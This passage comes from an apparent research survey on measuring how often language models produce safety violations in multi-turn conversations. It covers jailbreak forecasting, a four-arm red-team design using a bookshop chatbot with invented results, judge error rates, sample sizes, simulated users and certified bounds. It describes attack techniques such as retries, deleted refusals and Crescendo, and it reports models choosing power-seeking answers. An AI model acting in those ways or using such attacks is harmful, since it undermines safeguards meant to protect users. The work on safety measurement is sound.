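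Jones and colleagues tested this by using up to 1,000 requests for dangerous chemical and biological information to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the requests. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates here because they give developers a false sense of security. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation but misses every other way of giving the same information. A smaller test with repeated sampling, which counted any answer containing a telltale keyword, also produced accurate forecasts.

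In one of their experiments, which involved no attacker, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. The researchers measured how likely the model was to choose a power-seeking or otherwise misaligned answer to multiple-choice questions under each prompt. The forecasts of the highest probability were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. This setup is closer to ordinary use than a jailbreak, although a model may answer a multiple-choice question differently from how it acts in a conversation.

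The forecasts depend on the tested requests and the future ones coming from the same distribution, so forecasts made from jailbreaks apply only to more jailbreaks of the same kind. To forecast failures in ordinary use, researchers would need ordinary requests, which Jones and colleagues suggest taking from past usage or a small beta test. For long conversations, the "request" could be a saved history with its refusals intact, and researchers would have the model write the next reply many times. That would avoid both the attacker's wording and the deleted refusals, but it would cover only the next reply and not how the user responds to it. Jones and colleagues also consider searching for prompts that cause a rare behaviour, but warn that such a search can find cases too rare to come up in practice.

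## Measuring the unattacked rate with a matched control group

Attack logs leave out ordinary conversations, so researchers who want the unattacked rate have to collect those too. If they also run attacks on the same model and subjects, they can measure how much of the gap between the attacked and unattacked rates comes from retries and how much from the attacker's messages. None of the studies described so far makes all of these comparisons.

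### Four arms

Suppose researchers test the bookshop's chatbot on 100 detective novels, and the chatbot shouldn't name the murderer in any of them. They hold ten conversations about each novel in each of four conditions, or arms, and each conversation lasts at most ten turns.

| Arm | Who writes the messages | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Search | An attacker model | The attacker retries, backtracks or restarts within a fixed budget |
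| Single pass | The same attacker model | The refusal stays, and the attacker carries on |
| Replay | Nobody new: the researchers resend messages saved from the search arm | The refusal stays, and the next saved message follows |
| Ordinary | People or simulated users who want to talk about the novel | Users do whatever they normally would |

The replay arm uses the messages from the last conversation of every search, successful or not, and the target generates all its replies again. In the ordinary arm, users may edit a message or ask for a new answer.

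One judge grades all four arms without knowing which arm a conversation came from. An attacker's messages would reveal the arm, so the judge should see only the target's replies where possible. The grading judge should also be separate from the one that guides the attacker's search.

### A worked example

These results are invented, and they use the same rates as the earlier bookshop examples.

| Arm | Murderer named, out of 1,000 | 95% interval |
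|---|---|---|
| Search | 600 | 56.9–63.1% |
| Single pass | 200 | 17.6–22.6% |
| Replay | 300 | 27.2–32.9% |
| Ordinary | 50 | 3.7–6.5% |

The search and single-pass arms differ only in what the attacker may do after a refusal, so retries, deleted refusals and restarts together triple the success rate. The researchers could measure how much the deletions contribute by adding an arm in which the attacker gets just as many messages but every refusal stays in the history.

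The single-pass and ordinary arms differ in who writes the messages. The attacker's rate is four times the ordinary rate, and the difference reflects the attacker's wording and its persistence in seeking the name. With 1,000 conversations per arm, the 95% interval for this ratio runs from about 3.0 to 5.4.

Half of the search arm's success disappears on replay. The lost half depended on lucky replies, deleted refusals, or messages that no longer fit what the chatbot had just written. Replaying only the successful searches would give a higher success rate. If 285 of the 300 successful replays came from the 600 successful searches, the replay rate for those searches would be 47.5%.

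Comparing replay with the single pass is harder, because the saved messages benefit from the search but aren't adapted to new replies. The researchers can separate the two effects by also replaying the messages from the single-pass arm. If those succeed 14% of the time, losing the ability to adapt lowers the success rate by 6 percentage points (20% to 14%), and the wording that the search selected raises it by 16 (14% to 30%).

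Conversations in the ordinary arm start with the novel already under discussion, so researchers still have to multiply that arm's 5% rate by the share of ordinary conversations that reach that point. With the earlier figure of one in 50, the ordinary rate is 0.1%.

To test for drift, the researchers need another 1,000 ordinary conversations, each with 50 turns about other books before the same ten turns about the novel. Suppose 65 of them name the murderer, compared with 50 in the ordinary arm. The difference is 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −0.5 to 3.5, so it could easily be chance.

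### What to log

Researchers often can't repair a success rate after the experiment. Chouldechova and colleagues ran new experiments for their case study because the logs from earlier work weren't detailed enough to reanalyse. They also found that published code often leaves out how the success rate was calculated. A usable log of the four arms would contain:

- every message and reply, including those in branches that the attacker abandoned
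- the budget for each goal, in turns, retries, restarts and strategies
- the stopping rule, and whether each conversation ended in a violation, at the turn limit or because the attacker gave up
- the judge's true and false positive rates in each arm, measured against human labels
- the share of goals reached after one attempt, after two, and so on up to the limit

The judge's error rates need a separate estimate for each arm because attacks can produce unusual replies. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a finding that measured success falls as the target's replies get longer, and they suspect that the judge's errors vary with length. If the researchers know the error rates, they can turn the earlier formula around:

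true rate = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Suppose the judge flags 5.45% of conversations in the ordinary arm and catches 90% of real violations. The true violation rate is 5% if the judge wrongly flags 1% of acceptable conversations, but 2.8% if it wrongly flags 3%.

A report also has to count successes and trials in the same unit. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives an example from the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported four harmful cases, or 1.2% of prompts. The card doesn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640, so readers can't calculate the rate per response. The paper is a July 2026 preprint by a single author at a security firm's research lab, and much of it concerns what a result with no violations can establish.

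### How many conversations

If the true violation rate is p, the chance of seeing no violations in n independent conversations is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Kaur gives the number of clean trials that the exact formula requires:

| Rate to exclude | Conversations with no violation |
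|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

A single violation raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so 3,000 conversations would then rule out only rates above 0.16%. The judge needs the same kind of testing. To show that it wrongly flags fewer than one acceptable conversation in 1,000, people would have to check about 3,000 acceptable conversations and find that it flagged none.

Smaller samples can still be useful when violations are fairly common. Kaur calculates that 520 trials without a violation should shift the odds towards a rate of 0.5% rather than 1% by a factor of about 14. The same result should shift the odds towards 0.05% rather than 0.1% by a factor of only 1.3.

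Comparing two groups takes more data than bounding one rate. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,700 trials per group, using a one-sided 5% test. The invented drift result, 5% against 6.5%, would require about 3,000 conversations per group with the same test and chance of detection. Starting with the relevant subject saves much work, because a random sample of 1,000 bookshop conversations would contain only about one violation.

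These figures are valid only if the trials are independent, but ten conversations about one novel may well have correlated outcomes. If the correlation is 0.1, each novel's ten conversations count as about 5.3 independent ones by the earlier formula for linked agent runs, and all 1,000 count as about 526. The interval for the attacker's factor of four would widen to roughly 2.7 to 6.0, although comparing the arms novel by novel could recover some of the lost precision.

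The messages within one attack aren't independent trials either. An attacker who sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply, has run one trial. To run another, Kaur says, the attacker has to start again with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over.

### Simulated users

Few research groups can recruit thousands of people to chat with a model, so most would use language models to simulate the users in the ordinary arm. This substitution is the main threat to the experiment's validity, because the ordinary rate depends on how people behave, and language models imitate customers rather poorly.

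In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked 451 people to play customers in 165 airline and shop tasks, then gave the same tasks to 31 simulated users. The AI agent serving them completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. People wrote short messages in 29% of turns, compared with 1% for GPT-4o playing the customer. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of turns, compared with 15% for people. Simulated users also used less accusatory language than people and volunteered more information.

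Such differences could bias the ordinary rate a lot. Suppose that 90% of real customers accept the chatbot's first refusal and learn the murderer's name 3% of the time, while the other 10% argue and learn it 23% of the time. The overall rate is 5%, but a simulator whose customers never argue would give a rate of 3%. The estimate could also be too high if simulated users press harder than people do. Zhou and colleagues measured success at customer service, so their results don't show which error is more likely when measuring safety.

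In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the user. Among participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, the simulators were the worst substitutes for speakers of African American and Indian English.

Better prompts may not solve the problem. In a small test on 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulator's instructions to reflect what they had learned about real customers. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall realism score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. The best simulator in the main study scored 76.0, while people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

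Zhou and colleagues recommend checking a simulator by having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes easy and hard cases. Researchers who use human conversations to improve the simulator should set others aside to test it. Agreement among several simulators is reassuring, but it can't replace the human check because the simulators may all share the same fault.

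For the bookshop, 300 people might produce 15 violations, a rate of 5% with a 95% interval from 2.8% to 8.1%. A simulator with a 3% rate would fall within that interval, so comparing violation rates alone isn't enough. Comparing responses to refusals would easily show the difference, since about 30 of the 300 people would have argued with a refusal and none of the simulated customers would have.

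Researchers should therefore compare how often real and simulated users argue, rephrase, regenerate an answer or give up, looking at the whole spread of behaviour as well as the average. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) describes a method that groups similar behaviours and checks whether real and simulated users fall into the groups in the same proportions. Paid volunteers may care less about the answer than customers do, so a developer with access to real traffic can check both the volunteers and the simulated users against it.

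### Attacks that work on safe and unsafe models alike

A developer may also want to use an attack to find out whether its model is unsafe. Kaur argues that a high success rate doesn't help if the attack works nearly as well on safe models. Let q₁ be the chance that the attack succeeds against an unsafe model and q₀ the chance that it succeeds against a safe one. By Bayes' rule, a success multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by q₁/q₀, and a failure multiplies them by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀).

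| Success against unsafe models | Success against safe models | Effect of a success on the odds | Effect of a failure on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | × 9 | × 0.11 |
| 90% | 85% | × 1.06 | × 0.67 |
| 90% | 90% | × 1 | × 1 |

A developer who thinks a model is 50% likely to be unsafe, and then sees the attack in the middle row succeed, should raise that probability to 51.4%. Five independent successes would raise it to only 57%. Failures are more informative because this attack rarely fails. Kaur calculates that five failed campaigns provide 2.92 bits of evidence, enough to cut the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of about 7.6. The attack in the bottom row provides no evidence either way, although it succeeds 90% of the time.

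These percentages are illustrative. To measure q₁, researchers need a positive control, a model they know is unsafe. Kaur notes that AI companies routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests succeed against them. Estimating q₀ is harder still, because it requires a model that researchers have good reason to consider safe.

A study of drift could fine-tune one copy of a model to become careless late in long conversations and leave another copy unchanged. Suppose the search arm succeeded on 98% of goals against the careless copy and 97% against the unchanged one, while long ordinary conversations produced violations 5% and 1% of the time. Violations in ordinary conversations would then be good evidence of carelessness, while successful attacks would provide almost no evidence of it. A model trained to drift may not drift the way other models do, so this study would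 be a better test of the method than of how common drift is.

### Formal bounds for conversations

Some researchers calculate limits on a model's failure rate that hold with a stated confidence, or even with certainty, but each limit applies only to the conversations it covers. As Kaur points out, finding no failures on one set of prompts does not limit the failure rate on another set unless something links the two, because the model might fail only on prompts that the test almost never includes.

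The narrowest of these limits covers one prompt. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, treat the possible answers to a prompt as a tree that branches at each piece of text. They steer a search towards the harmful branches and add up the exact probabilities of the harmful answers it finds. The total is a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of an answer that the classifier labels harmful. A saved conversation could serve as the prompt, but the bound would cover only the randomness in the model's next reply, not the differences among users.

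In *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) certify the risk over a stated distribution of conversations. They started with 68 harmful goals. For each goal, language models wrote questions about people and books connected with it, and the researchers kept 100 of these and linked those with similar meanings. They then sampled sequences of questions at random, for example by following the links. They sent 50 sequences per goal to the target, had GPT-4o judge the replies and calculated a 95% confidence interval for the chance of a harmful answer. The table shows the median intervals for cybercrime goals.

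| Target | Path of related questions | Path ending near the goal | Path that adapts to refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0.1–10.6% | 0.1–10.6% | 0.0–7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.3–37.1% | 19.5–46.7% | 19.5–46.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 47.2–75.3% | 54.3–81.3% | 54.3–81.3% |

If none of the 50 sequences fails, the interval still includes failure rates of up to 7.1%. This limit is slightly above 3/50, or 6%, because the researchers used a two-sided interval. The intervals don't account for errors by the judge.

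Refusals stay in the history and nobody retries, so these results are close to single-pass rates for an attacker with a fixed list of questions. They aren't ordinary rates, because every question came from a list built around a harmful goal. The two three-turn specifications in *Lumos* (2025), also on certification, have the same limitation because harm-eliciting questions drive both conversations. The same statistics would work for conversations with ordinary users. The certificate would then bound the ordinary rate, but a useful bound on a rate near 0.1% would require thousands of conversations instead of 50.

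Other bounds rest on assumptions about how a model behaves from one context to the next. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, a training method unrelated to the attack of the same name, limit the expected number of unsafe replies in a conversation after safety training on single requests:

risk ≤ [1 − ρ × (1 − e^(2ε − Δ))] × B + L

Here ρ is the share of the risk that the training examples cover, Δ measures how strongly training suppresses harmful text in those examples, and ε allows for differences between the examples and real conversations. L is any risk that training adds elsewhere. B is the risk that the old model would have at the points that conversations with the new model reach. If ρ is 0.8, Δ is 2 and ε is 0.5, the bound is about 49% of B, plus L. If ε is 1, the bound guarantees no reduction. The bound averages over conversations in which someone runs an attack. B isn't the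 old model's risk in its own conversations, so the bound doesn't prove that training made the model safer.

Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, bound the worst case instead of an average. If the chance of staying safe is at least p on every turn, the chance of staying safe for k turns is at least p^k. They improve on this bound by grouping similar conversation histories into clusters and bounding the risk within and between clusters separately. In their example, the chance of staying safe is at least 98% for a turn within a cluster and at least 70% for a move to another cluster. Over 20 turns with three moves, the guarantee is 0.98^17 × 0.7^3, or about 24%, compared with 12% from a uniform 90% per turn. They also derive a bound from "safety persistence", the assumption that on each turn the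 conversation probably stays safe and keeps most of its distance from the unsafe region. In their experiments, they used sampling to estimate how strongly this assumption holds.

The user in this worst case is an adversary who may change only a few characters of a reference message, up to five in the main experiments. The guarantee does not cover a customer who asks a new question in their own words. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it does not cover Crescendo either. They tested Crescendo-style attacks and found that the models stayed safe more often than the bounds required, but this is an experimental result, not part of the proof.

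The simple per-turn bound also shrinks as the conversation gets longer, even for a model that never drifts. At 95% per turn, it falls from 60% after ten turns to 8% after 50.
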